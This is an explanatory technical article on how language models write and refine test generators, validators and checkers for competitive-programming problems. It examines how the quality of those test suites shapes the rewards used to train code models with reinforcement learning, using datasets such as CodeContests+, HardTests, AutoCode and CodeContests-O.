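# Refining LLM-written test generators with execution feedback, and what it means for code rewards in reinforcement learning

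## How test suites become rewards for code-writing models

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. For a model that writes programs, the usual way to score an attempt is to run the program on a set of tests for the problem, called a test suite. The program normally has to pass every test to earn the reward. A buggy program can therefore earn the reward if the suite misses its bug, and a faulty test can deny the reward to a correct program.

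Researchers rarely have good test suites to start from, so they make their own. At first they altered existing tests; more recently they have had language models write test generators, which are programs that produce tests. These generators also contain mistakes. One way to find and fix these mistakes is to run the tests on solutions known to be right or wrong, see which solutions the tests misclassify, and have the language model revise the generator. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built tests for 11,682 problems this way.

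### Contest problems and judged submissions

Nearly all of this work draws on competitive programming, in which people race to write programs that solve small, self-contained problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DeepMind's program-writing system, describes the usual format. Contestants have about three hours to solve five to ten problems, and a server runs each submitted program on tests they cannot see.

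One example is Backspace, a problem from the contest site Codeforces. The program reads two strings, s and t, and must decide whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing the Backspace key in place of some of the letters. From "ababa" it is possible to get "ba" but not "bb". The problem statement specifies the input format and limits (here, at most 200,000 letters in all) and gives a small worked example. The program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

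Because of the limits, a program with correct logic should still fail if it is too slow. For example, a program could try every possible choice of letters to replace. That means 32 choices for a five-letter string, but the program would never finish on a string of 100,000 letters, so only a long input will reveal the problem.

A system called an online judge runs the tests. According to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017), the judge checks on each test that the program ran without errors, stayed within its resource limits, and produced output that obeys the rules of the problem. A submission that passes every test receives the verdict "accepted". Codeforces shows people's submissions with their verdicts, so public datasets contain many judged submissions. In the training set of CodeContests, which Li and colleagues assembled, the average problem has about 920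 judged submissions, a little over a third of them correct, and about 15 of the hidden tests.

Fifteen tests might be enough if they were the right ones, but Codeforces cuts off the display of any test longer than about 400 characters. According to the dataset card for Open-R1's Codeforces collection on Hugging Face, the most demanding tests are usually the very large ones, so the tests that remain are often easy enough for a brute-force program to pass. A Backspace test with 100,000 letters, for example, would be lost. Most other platforms do not release their tests at all, according to *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). But the USA Computing Olympiad publishes its test data, as *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) notes, and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, licenses its tests to people who want to build reward signals.

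Sending the model's programs to the real judge would be far too slow for rewards during training, according to *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), although the paper considers the judge's verdicts a good way to check home-made tests. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rules out automated testing on public judges altogether, because it could swamp the queues that human contestants use.

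### From verdicts to rewards

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a fixed program computes the score. For code, that program runs the test suite. Previously, the score came from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces the shift to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and to open training recipes such as Tulu 3.

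Work on code often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several programs for the same problem, and the tests score each one. *Ockhamareto* (2026) gives the rule in its simplest form, which subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, then makes programs above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

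Suppose the policy writes eight programs for Backspace and two of them pass. Wang and colleagues used a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 for anything else, so the group's average would be −0.5. The two that passed are 1.5 above the average and the six failures are 0.5 below it, so the update moves the policy towards programs like those two. GRPO is appealing partly because it needs less compute and memory than PPO, an older method that trains an extra network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group average instead.

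The comparison works only if rewards differ within the group. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, each one scores the group average, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A suite with one impossible test has this effect on every group, however good the programs are. No one reads the programs during training, so if one of the two passing Backspace programs is the hopelessly slow one and the suite has only short strings, training reinforces it as much as the good one.

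### The test suite as a classifier

Wang and colleagues treat a test suite as a binary classifier, something that sorts solutions into two bins, and measure it as one would measure a medical test. Suppose a problem has ten solutions whose correctness is already known, five of them correct and five incorrect:

| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct solutions | 4 | 1 (false negative) | TPR = 4/5 = 80% |
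| 5 incorrect solutions | 2 (false positives) | 3 | TNR = 3/5 = 60% |

A test suite's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. A false positive is an incorrect solution that the suite accepts, which leads training to reward bad code. A false negative is a correct solution that the suite rejects, which leads training to punish good code.

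Either rate is easy to push to 100%. An empty suite gets a perfect TPR by accepting every solution, and a suite with one impossible test gets a perfect TNR by rejecting every solution. Raising one rate can also lower the other. A solution has to pass every test, so an extra test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. Adding tests can therefore reduce false positives, but fixing false negatives requires repairing or removing a test. Wang and colleagues attribute a low TPR mostly to wrong tests, since a correct program should pass any test with a legal input and the right expected output. They attribute a low TNR mostly to tests that cover too little.

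In practice, a "correct" solution is one that the official judge accepted, and official judges miss bugs too. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI coding agents write new tests for AtCoder problems and ran them on 20,375 accepted submissions. One agent's tests exposed bugs in 589 submissions, and the tests from five agents together exposed bugs in 906. *Beyond the Verdict* uses 1,046 submissions to another site, the Universal Online Judge, that passed the standard tests but were later "hacked", meaning that another user found a legal input that broke the program.

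When a new test catches a bug like this, the result counts as a false negative, even though the error is in the solution's label. On the AtCoder sample, even a perfect suite would score a TPR of at most about 96%. Xie and colleagues object to CodeContests-O because it takes the official verdict as the truth, so its loop would treat the test that found the bug as faulty and revise it.

### From mutated tests to revised ones

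Li and colleagues faced a shortage of tests while building CodeContests, so they made more by mutating the ones they had. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. A mutated input has no expected output and may break the rules of the problem, so they ran 30 correct solutions on each one and kept it only if all 30 produced the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem.

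To estimate the effect, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. With the original tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong, compared with 4% after they added the mutated tests and dropped thinly tested problems. The same kind of check on two earlier datasets found that 60% were wrong for APPS and 30% for HumanEval.

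The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true figure could easily be 10%. It also describes the validation problems, which had an average of 190 mutated tests each. The training problems, which would supply the rewards, averaged 79, and Li and colleagues did not remove the problems with few tests from that set. The 4% is the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, although they call it a false positive rate. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of *wrong* programs that it accepts, or 1 − TNR. In the table of ten solutions, the first figure would be 2 out of 6 and the second 2 out of 5. The two can differ by much more, because the first depends heavily on how many wrong programs the model produces.

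Li and colleagues also reported that slow programs still passed. Of the accepted programs, 46% were wrong or too slow, down from 88%. Mutation could be expected to miss many slow programs, since changing a digit or a letter in a short input usually gives another short input.

Size alone may not be enough either. In an example from He and colleagues, the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a naive program walks from each node to the root separately. Random trees are shallow, so even with 100,000 nodes the walks take only about a million steps in total. If the tree is one long chain, they take about five billion. A suite can therefore contain any number of huge random trees without revealing that the program is too slow.

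Later audits found that many of the mutated tests violated the constraints in the problem statements. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% were valid. Agreement among 30 solutions had not guaranteed that a test was valid. If a problem promises a graph without cycles and a mutation creates one, 30 programs may happen to print the same meaningless answer while another correct program crashes.

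They also tried the suites on real submissions to 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of correct solutions, which makes the problems useless for training. This happened because some tests were illegal and because many problems allow several right answers, but CodeContests had no problem-specific checkers to accept them.

When Shi and colleagues removed the illegal tests for a sample of problems, the remaining tests still accepted many incorrect solutions. On the 1,000 problems that needed only an ordinary comparison of outputs, the CodeContests tests accepted 99% of correct solutions but rejected only 76% of incorrect ones. The CodeContests+ tests, which come from generators written by a language model, did better overall, accepting 96% of correct solutions and rejecting 86% of incorrect ones, but about one in seven incorrect solutions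 still passed.

In CodeContests+ and most contemporary work, the language model writes tests without revising them based on how they judge real solutions. It reads the problem, guesses what mistakes programmers are likely to make, and writes a generator to catch them. He and colleagues prompt the model to describe flawed programs and then produce inputs that would break them, but the model invents these programs. CodeContests+ sends illegal inputs back to the model with an explanation, but not solutions that the tests misjudged. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million real submissions against their tests, but only to evaluate the finished tests.

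Cai and colleagues call this open-loop generation, and their main change is to use the submissions earlier. They run a first draft of the tests on known correct and incorrect solutions, report the misjudged ones to the language model, and have it revise the generator before the next round. In the tree problem, a one-pass generator that makes only random trees would pass the naive program, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. With revision, the report lists that program as an incorrect solution that passed, which can prompt the model to add a long chain. This works only if someone has submitted the naive program.

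## The generator, validator and checker programs

The simplest way to get tests from a language model is to have it write the inputs as text, but large inputs are too long. Wang and colleagues give the example of a graph with a million vertices, which would not fit in a model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). So the model instead writes a generator, a program that prints the input when run. Xie and colleagues let their models either write inputs directly or supply a program, since a program is the only practical way to produce maximum-size inputs.

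He and colleagues measured how much the generators contribute. Their dataset, HardTests, combines inputs from generators with about ten short inputs per problem that the model writes as text, none longer than 300 characters. They ran the test suites on programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With the short inputs alone, 42% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding the generated inputs raised this share to 79% overall, and from 8% to 56% on the hardest problems. The added inputs lowered the share of correct programs that passed by less than one percentage point.

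### One generator, many commands

A generator takes its settings from the command line, so one program can produce many different inputs. Here is a small generator for the tree problem from the previous section, which asks for the sum of the distances from every node to the root. Node 1 is the root, and each line of the input after the first gives the next node's parent and the length of the edge between them.

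```cpp
#include "testlib.h"
#include <cstdio>
#include <string>

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerGen(argc, argv, 1);
    int n = opt<int>("n");
    std::string shape = opt<std::string>("shape");
    printf("%d\n", n);
    for (int v = 2; v <= n; v++) {
        int parent = (shape == "chain") ? v - 1 : rnd.next(1, v - 1);
        printf("%d %d\n", parent, rnd.next(1, 1000));
    }
}
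```

Two commands produce two very different tests:

```
./gen -n 100000 -shape random
./gen -n 100000 -shape chain
```

The first command attaches each node to a randomly chosen earlier one, which produces a shallow tree. The second attaches each node to the one just before it, which produces the long chain that a naive solution cannot process within the time limit. Each input is about a megabyte of text.

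The sketch uses testlib, a C++ library that Codeforces developed for people who set contest problems. One reason to use it is that its random numbers are reproducible. *Generators with testlib.h* (xuanquang1999, 2019) explains that a generator should print the same test on any machine and with any compiler. C++'s own random functions do not guarantee this. Testlib seeds its random numbers with a hash of the command's arguments (a number computed from their text), so the same command always gives the same test, and changing any argument gives new random numbers.

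Wang and colleagues used this to get extra tests easily, by adding a meaningless label to the end of a command. The generator ignores the label, but the label changes the seed. Adding a label to the first command above would give a new random tree, but adding one to the second would give the same chain with different edge lengths, which is nearly the same test.

### How CodeContests+ builds its inputs

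For each problem in CodeContests+, the model first reads the statement and summarises the constraints on the input. It then lists mistakes that contestants might make and corner cases they might get wrong. Next, it writes the generator and about 20 commands meant to cover small inputs, large inputs and every special type it has thought of. A reference solution runs on each input to produce the expected output.

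One published example is a Codeforces problem about a garden, which is a grid of at most 200 squares with flowers growing on each. Up to seven squares are important, and the task is to connect them with concrete while killing as few flowers as possible. The model's generator has settings for the height, the width, the number of important squares and a "type", which can put the important squares in the corners, in a line or in a block, or set every flower count to its minimum or maximum. The 20 commands produce gardens ranging from a single square to a 10-by-20 grid with seven important squares, including a strip 100 squares long and two wide.

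Running every command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each one five times with different seeds gives 98. That is less than five times as many, presumably because some commands don't use randomness and print the same input for every seed.

Wang and colleagues also adapted testlib to be easier for language models to use, since a model that recalls a library incorrectly writes code that will not compile. *Solvita* (2026), a system of cooperating models for competitive programming, requires testlib for both generators and validators, and forbids generators that print the same test regardless of the seed.

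### Validators

Generators written this way often contain errors. The one for the garden problem checks that the grid has no more than 200 squares, but it does not check the problem's other limit, that each side is at most 100. None of the 20 commands breaks that limit, but a command for a 1-by-200 grid would produce an illegal input.

A validator is a second program that catches such inputs. It checks one input against the constraints in the problem statement and reports any violated constraint and, where possible, the line. In CodeContests+, the model that wrote the generator receives this report and revises the generator and its commands until all the inputs pass. The model also receives an error message if the generator fails to compile or takes too long. Human problem setters also need validators. Wang and colleagues mention a faulty test in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main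 university programming contest.

A language model writes the validator too, so Wang and colleagues check it by running it on the sample inputs in the problem statement. These inputs are legal, so a validator that rejects one is wrong, and the model gets the sample and the validator's output to help it fix the error. This check can't catch a validator that is too permissive, since one that accepted every input would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to detect a constraint that the model has overlooked, and that a few illegal tests get through as a result.

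Their example validator shows how easily this can happen. The problem, Color the Map Extreme, describes countries as polygons and guarantees that no two of them overlap. To detect overlaps, the validator, which runs to about 200 lines, checks whether a corner of one polygon lies strictly inside another and whether any of their edges cross. Neither is true of two identical polygons, so the validator would accept two countries drawn exactly on top of each other, and no sample input would reveal the mistake.

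This matters for the audit of the older CodeContests tests, because the 67.1% counted as valid were the ones that passed these validators. The true share of legal tests is lower if the validators overlook constraints and higher if some are too strict. The CodeContests+ tests all pass because the same validators had already filtered them, so their pass rate is not independent evidence of quality.

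Separate evidence suggests that the older tests were bad, though. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of models making many attempts at the same problem, ran the CodeContests suites on the dataset's own list of correct solutions. Of the 122 problems in the test set with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one "correct" solution that failed. The study attributed the failures to illegal inputs and the lack of checkers, the same two causes that Wang and colleagues gave.

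Two later systems test whether their validators both accept legal inputs and reject illegal ones. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) has the model write 40 inputs for each problem, 10 legal and 30 just barely illegal. The model then writes three validators, and *AutoCode* keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the input gives the size of a box and a length K, and the problem guarantees that two perpendicular segments of at least that length fit inside. In a 4-by-4 box, K = 5 is legal but K = 6 is not, because even the diagonal is only about 5.66 long. A validator that checked only that each number was in its allowed range would accept both. However, the model also labels the 40 inputs, so if it has misread a constraint, the labels and all three validators may share the error.

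Shi and colleagues have a model attack the validator with illegal inputs that it might accept and unusual legal ones that it might reject. The model patches the validator whenever an attack succeeds. They needed a human expert to write or repair a validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. Some constraints are difficult to check. For example, if a problem guarantees that a graph has a Hamiltonian path (a route that visits every vertex exactly once), confirming that an input is legal could mean determining whether such a path exists, which is a famously hard problem.

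Even a perfect validator would establish only that an input is legal. The random tree and the chain in the sketch are both legal, so both would pass, even though only one of them exposes the slow program.

### Checkers

Comparing a program's output with the expected output is enough for many problems, but not for those with more than one correct output. Topological sorting, for example, means putting items in an order that respects a list of dependencies. If the items are A, B and C, and the only rule is that A must come before C, then ABC, ACB and BAC are all correct. A reference solution prints only one of these, so a plain comparison would reject a program that printed either of the others.

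Storing every right answer is impractical because *n* items can have as many as *n*! valid orders, which is over two quintillion for 20 items. A checker instead reads the input and the program's output and tests the answer directly. It confirms that the output lists each item exactly once, records each item's position, and checks that the first item of each dependency pair comes before the second. This takes very little time even for a large graph.

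Some checkers also need the reference solution's output. In the garden problem, several layouts can kill the minimum number of flowers. The checker adds up the flowers under the program's concrete, compares the total with the minimum the reference solution found, and then searches outward from one important square to confirm that the concrete reaches all the others.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have multiple right answers, and He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in HardTests needed more than a plain comparison of outputs. In CodeContests+, the model first decides whether a problem has more than one right answer. If so, it writes a new checker. Otherwise, it picks one of eight ready-made checkers, which handle cases such as decimals that need to match only within a small tolerance, or "yes" and "no" in any mix of capital and lowercase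 letters.

To test a checker, Wang and colleagues give it the sample output from the problem statement twice, once as the program's answer and once as the reference answer. A checker that rejects the sample must be wrong, but one that only compares the two texts would always pass, because they are identical. Wang and colleagues report that most checker errors occur on problems with several right answers and usually consist of rejecting a correct one, which their test would often miss.

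Zhou and colleagues again choose the best of three candidate checkers, using 40 cases that each pair a plausible output with its correct verdict. Shi and colleagues attack the checker with wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that differ from the reference. A model can easily misjudge which outputs are right, so they restrict these attacks to tiny inputs, require the model to show its reasoning, and have a second model review the result before they change the checker.

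### Testing CodeContests+ on real submissions

Validators and sample outputs don't show how well a finished suite separates correct programs from incorrect ones. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem in CodeContests. They kept the problems with at least ten of each, which left 10,166 of the 11,690 problems and 1.72 million submissions. Each submission ran on an average of about 200 tests across the old and new suites, for a total of more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

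They then counted the problems on which a suite's TPR and TNR were both at least 90%. With five runs per command, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests, which has about the same number of tests. With one run per command, it had a quarter as many tests as CodeContests but over 80% more problems that met the standard. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from having more tests.

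CodeContests+ replaced the inputs and added checkers at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The comparison also excludes the roughly 1,500 problems with too few submissions.

### HardTests and AutoCode

HardTests and AutoCode use the same kinds of program as CodeContests+, but differ in how they make inputs, where they get expected outputs and how they handle illegal inputs.

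| | Inputs | Expected outputs | Illegal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ (Wang and colleagues) | One generator per problem, about 20 commands | A reference solution | Reported to the model, which revises the generator |
| HardTests (He and colleagues) | Short inputs written as text, plus several Python functions | Agreement between human-written solutions | Discarded |
| AutoCode (Zhou and colleagues) | Small cases tried exhaustively, random and extreme cases, and cases meant to make slow programs time out | A reference solution | Discarded |

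For an ordinary problem in HardTests, the model writes a function that makes random inputs, and He and colleagues run it 20 times. This works badly when the answer is "yes" or "no". In Backspace, the letter-deleting problem from the previous section, two long random strings of similar length would almost always give "no", so a program that printed "no" every time would pass. For such problems the model writes a separate function for each answer. For "yes", the function could choose the first string at random, simulate someone typing it with occasional backspaces, and use the result as the second string.

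Working backwards like this also helps with constraints that are hard to check. In one example from He and colleagues, the input is an array of sums calculated from a hidden permutation, and the task is to recover the permutation. A random array would almost never be legal, and checking whether it was would mean solving the problem. So the generator makes the permutation first and calculates the array from it. The validator checks only the length and the range, because He and colleagues allow the model to skip any constraint that would take too long to verify.

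To get the expected outputs, they run up to eight human-written solutions. If two of these give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, they accept the outputs as reliable. They attempted 32,500 problems and ended up with tests for 26,600. The most common cause of failure, affecting 6.6% of problems, was that all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong. The abstract of an earlier version of the work, *HardTests*, puts the dataset at 47,000 problems, which matches the number that He and colleagues collected before removing those without a usable solution.

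He and colleagues report accuracy as precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, which is the same as the TPR. On programs by the 7B model, HardTests had a precision of 79%, against 52% for CodeContests and 61% for TACO, a dataset whose inputs a language model wrote directly as text. On human submissions, precision was 79% for HardTests, 78% for CodeContests and 81% for TACO, although HardTests still accepted more of the correct programs than either. He and colleagues think HardTests has a larger advantage on model-written programs because more of the incorrect ones are too slow (30%, compared with 15% of the incorrect human ones), and large generated inputs are particularly good at catching slow programs. If so, the human figures understate how useful the tests are for training, where a model writes all the programs.

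Zhou and colleagues measured how often a test suite's verdict matches the official one, using 7,538 problems that appear in all the main datasets, with 13 correct and 13 incorrect human submissions for each. AutoCode matched 91.1% of the time, and HardTests, the next best, 81.0%. AutoCode accepted 3.7% of the incorrect submissions and rejected 14.1% of the correct ones.

The abstract of *AutoCode* compares the result for HardTests with a higher figure, close to 99%, from a different trial. That trial used 720 recent Codeforces problems and programs written by language models, and GPT-5 built the tests instead of the older o3. Zhou and colleagues could not run the earlier methods on those problems because the code was not public. In the like-for-like trial, the advantage is about ten percentage points. HardTests rejected 26% of correct human submissions in that trial, but only 7% in the one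 by He and colleagues. The problems and submissions were different, which may or may not explain so large a gap.

It is also unclear how much AutoCode gains from choosing among three validators and three checkers. On the 720 problems, the full system rejected 1.2% of correct programs. Without the selection step for validators or for checkers, the figure rose to 1.3% or 1.4%, within the margin of error of 0.3 points. Zhou and colleagues say the step helps weaker models more. Rewording the prompts made a clearer difference, since the system rejected 2.9% of correct programs without it.

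Zhou and colleagues describe AutoCode as a closed loop, while Cai and colleagues class it with the open-loop methods. Both descriptions are fair, because AutoCode tests its own validators and checkers but, for ordinary problems, doesn't improve its tests by running them on incorrect solutions. The HardTests and CodeContests+ pipelines don't either. AutoCode does use incorrect programs for interactive problems, in which a solution sends queries and receives replies instead of reading all its input at the start. The model plants small bugs in the reference solution, such as a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to". It also writes three candidate versions of the program that replies to the queries, and AutoCode keeps the one that accepts the original solution and rejects the most altered copies. The model invents these bugs, though, and AutoCode uses the results only to choose between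 finished candidates.

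## The refinement loop, step by step

Unlike the earlier pipelines, CodeContests-O revises its tests after trying them on known solutions. Cai and colleagues set two goals for each problem: every known correct solution should pass every test, and every known incorrect solution should fail at least one. TPR and TNR measure how close the tests come to the first and second goals, respectively.

### The algorithm

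The loop needs the problem statement, a reference solution and a pool of correct and incorrect solutions. Cai and colleagues first clean the pool by running each solution on the sample tests from the statement. They discard solutions that fail to compile or run, as well as supposedly correct solutions that fail a sample test. This leaves an average of 309 correct and 594 incorrect solutions per problem.

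The loop then runs separately for each problem:

```
generator, commands, checker = first draft from the model

for round in 0, 1, 2, 3:
    inputs = run every command with the generator
    tests  = pair each input with the reference solution's output
    run all correct and incorrect solutions on the tests

    TPR = share of correct solutions that pass every test
    TNR = share of incorrect solutions that fail at least one test
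    if (TPR >= 0.95 and TNR >= 0.90) or round == 3:
        return tests, generator, commands, checker

    report = correct solutions that failed
           + incorrect solutions that passed
           + errors from the generator and the reference solution

    edits, removals, additions = model(statement, generator, commands, report)
    generator = generator with the edits applied
    commands  = commands - removals + additions
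    checker   = model's revision of the checker
```

Round 0 tries out the first draft, so the loop allows at most three revisions. The model is GPT-5, and all programs run in SandboxFusion, an open-source system for executing code safely.

In the general method, the model writes the first generator itself, much as in CodeContests+. To save computation, Cai and colleagues started the released dataset from the CodeContests+ generators instead. GPT-5 receives the problem statement and the existing generator, summarises the constraints, proposes small improvements to it and writes a list of commands. The round 0 tests therefore differ from the CodeContests+ tests even before any solution has run on them.

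The stopping rule allows a test suite to accept up to one in ten incorrect solutions, but to reject at most one in twenty correct ones. Zhou and colleagues had the opposite priority for AutoCode. They wanted to use its tests as rewards, so they paid particular attention to rejecting incorrect programs.

Cai and colleagues allow at most three revisions per problem to limit computation. The finished suites have about 40 tests each, so running 900 solutions on every test takes about 36,000 program runs per problem in each round, or about 420 million for all 11,682 problems. The average TPR of the finished dataset is about 89%, so some problems must have used all three revisions without reaching 95%. The published procedure has no step that restores an earlier version if a revision makes the tests worse.

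### What the model receives and returns

After each unsuccessful round, the model gets a prompt that contains:

- the current generator and list of commands
- the input that each command produced
- error messages from any commands that failed to run
- correct solutions that failed, and the tests they failed on
- incorrect solutions that passed
- any tests on which the reference solution itself failed
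- the summary of input constraints from the first draft

A single input can be a megabyte of text, which is far too long to include in the prompt. Placeholders therefore replace long inputs and outputs, and the prompt refers to each long input by the command that produced it. The model has to work out what the input looked like from the command and the generator. If a solution failed and its output is missing, the model is instructed to reason from the solution's code alone.

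Cai and colleagues ask the model to identify commands that make the reference solution fail, commands that make correct solutions fail, and commands that don't help separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The model outputs edits to the generator, commands to remove, and commands to add.

Each edit is a search-and-replace pair, in which the model copies a fragment of the generator exactly and supplies its replacement. Cai and colleagues ask for several small edits instead of one large one, so that the rest of the program stays unchanged. They also warn the model about common testlib mistakes, such as calling a shuffle function that testlib's random-number generator doesn't have.

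If the copied fragment doesn't match the generator exactly, the program that applies the edits skips that edit. The model writes its new commands for the edited generator, so a command might specify a type of array that the generator still can't produce. The next prompt includes the current generator and any resulting error messages, so the model can try again, but it has used up one of its three revisions.

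Cai and colleagues compress the context after each revision. Once the model has replied, they delete the old draft and the report, and put the revised generator and commands in place of the model's first answer, as if it had written them straight away. This keeps the prompt from growing with each round, but it also removes the record of what went wrong before. The model could add back a bad command that it had removed two rounds earlier.

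**Revising the checker.** The model writes and revises a checker alongside the generator, following the same procedure. Revising them together makes sense because a new kind of input can expose a fault in the checker. For example, a checker for a graph problem might work until the generator produces a graph with no edges.

### Repairing a false negative

When the suite rejects a correct solution, at least one test must be at fault, assuming the solution's label is right. The input may be illegal, the expected output may be wrong, or the checker may be too strict. The faulty test is fairly easy to find because the report lists the tests that the correct solutions failed. The model can then remove the test's command, correct the generator or change the checker.

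The model is instructed to replace any command that makes a correct solution fail. It cannot dispute the solution's label, the weakness Xie and colleagues object to.

The loop detects an illegal input only if that input makes the reference solution or another correct solution fail. Cai and colleagues describe their first stage as a generator-validator method, but the steps they list don't include running a validator.

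Running the reference solution alone is a poor way to detect illegal tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined about 200 generated tests for each of roughly 3,300 problems. Their validators rejected around 30% of the tests as illegal, but they observed no failures when running the reference solutions. When they inspected the accepted tests by hand, about 10% were also illegal.

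One of their examples shows how this happens. The input gives a tree and, for each node, the sum of its distances to all the other nodes. The task is to recover the edge lengths, which the problem statement guarantees are positive integers. One test is a chain of eight nodes with the sums 32, 28, 22, 16, 16, 22, 28 and 32. Moving from the first node to the second brings you closer to seven nodes and further from one, so the sum should fall by six times the length of the edge. It falls by 4, so the edge would have to be two-thirds of a unit long. The reference solution printed 0 for that edge, and its meaningless output became the expected answer. The validator also missed the problem, and the test rejected correct programs written by the model Qwen3-32B.

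With hundreds of correct solutions in the pool, some would probably handle an illegal input differently from the others and reveal the problem. But as with the mutated CodeContests tests, agreement between solutions doesn't prove that an input is legal.

A simpler approach is to discard suspicious tests without diagnosing them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the model writes ten separate input generators for each problem. The method keeps a generator's tests only if the generator runs successfully and at least two verified human solutions agree on every output. This removes many faulty tests but doesn't show which incorrect programs would pass the remaining ones.

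### Repairing a false positive

When the suite accepts an incorrect solution, it is usually missing an input that exposes the bug, though its existing tests may all be good. To add that input, the model has to find the bug in the program, think of a legal input that triggers it, and write a command that produces the input. If the generator can't produce that kind of input, the model must first extend the generator.

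Finding an input that breaks an incorrect program is harder than removing a bad test. Shi and colleagues gave models incorrect programs that had passed a weaker set of tests and asked them to write inputs that would make the programs fail. The models could run the programs and revise their inputs. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 65% of the programs. GPT-5-Mini broke 51%, or 47% when it couldn't revise its inputs. These models worked on one program at a time, whereas the refinement loop may have to deal with dozens in one report.

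The same difference in difficulty appears when researchers train models to write tests. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reward a model for any test whose stated output matches the reference solution's, then also require the test to make a particular incorrect program fail. They report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost no reward for long periods when training started with the harder requirement.

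Adding an input doesn't fix every false positive. The suite may already contain the right input but have a checker that accepts a wrong answer to it, or a validator that is too strict may reject the input that is needed. Shi and colleagues found such a validator in CodeContests+, for a problem about memory blocks whose sizes are powers of two. The problem statement allows an exponent of 0, which means a block of size 1, but the validator required an exponent of at least 1. No test could include the smallest block, so a program that handled it wrongly could pass.

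They also found a validator that was too permissive. A problem about a social network limits friendships to 100,000, but the validator allowed about two million. Correct programs designed for the stated limit could run out of time on an input that exceeds it, which would cause false negatives.

Wang and colleagues write that incorrect tests can cause both false positives and false negatives. Such tests cause false positives only indirectly. An illegal test can take the place of a useful one, or it can reject incorrect programs for irrelevant reasons and so make the suite seem better than it is.

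### The trade-off from adding tests

The two repairs can work against each other because a solution has to pass every test. Let A(T) be the set of solutions that pass every test in a suite T. After adding a test t, the accepted solutions are those that were already in A(T) and also pass t:

```
A(T + t) = A(T) ∩ {solutions that pass t}
```

Adding a test to T can't enlarge A(T), the set of accepted solutions, so the numbers of accepted correct and incorrect solutions can each only fall or stay the same. With a fixed pool of solutions, TPR can therefore only fall or stay the same, and TNR can only rise or stay the same. Removing a test has the opposite effect on both rates.

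Small errors add up quickly. Suppose a suite has 40 tests, about the average for CodeContests-O, and each one independently rejects a correct solution 0.28% of the time. The chance of passing all 40 is

```
(1 - 0.0028)^40 ≈ 0.894
```

so TPR is already down to about 89%. With 100 such tests it would be about 76%. To reach the loop's target of 95% with 40 tests, each test could reject a correct solution no more than about 0.13% of the time, or once in nearly 800 attempts.

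Real test errors are not independent, though. Cai and colleagues measured the versions of CodeContests+ that run each command once, three times and five times:

| Runs per command | Average tests | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 62 | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 97 | 83.8% | 89.4% |

TPR fell and TNR rose, as expected. But TPR fell by less than two points, whereas nearly four times as many tests would have cut it from 86% to about 55% if the errors had been independent. It probably fell so little because rerunning a faulty command usually produces another test with the same fault, which rejects many of the same correct solutions. For a similar reason, the first 36 extra tests raised TNR by almost three points, but the next 36 raised it by only half a point.

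The overlap between errors makes repair more worthwhile. A suite with one illegal test that rejects 11% of correct solutions has a TPR of 89%, and a suite with 40 slightly unreliable tests can have the same TPR. Removing the illegal test would raise the first suite's TPR to 100%, whereas all 40 unreliable tests in the second would need fixing.

New tests also give a better trade-off between rejecting incorrect programs and accepting correct ones when they target particular bugs. On 1,000 problems with several right answers, Shi and colleagues added tests written to break specific incorrect programs. TNR rose from 84.0% to 96.1%, while TPR fell only from 96.6% to 96.4%. They attribute the fall to real bugs in solutions that the official judge had accepted.

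Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea when they select tests, keeping a test only if it makes at least one faulty program fail. On a fixed pool of programs, a test that catches no faulty programs can't raise TNR but can still lower TPR. But removing it carries some risk, because it might catch a bug that no program in the pool has.

The refinement loop can raise both rates at once because, besides adding tests, it removes tests, corrects the generator and changes the checker. In Shi and colleagues' work, improving the checkers raised TPR by about one point and TNR by about two, because some of the old checkers had been too strict and others too lenient.

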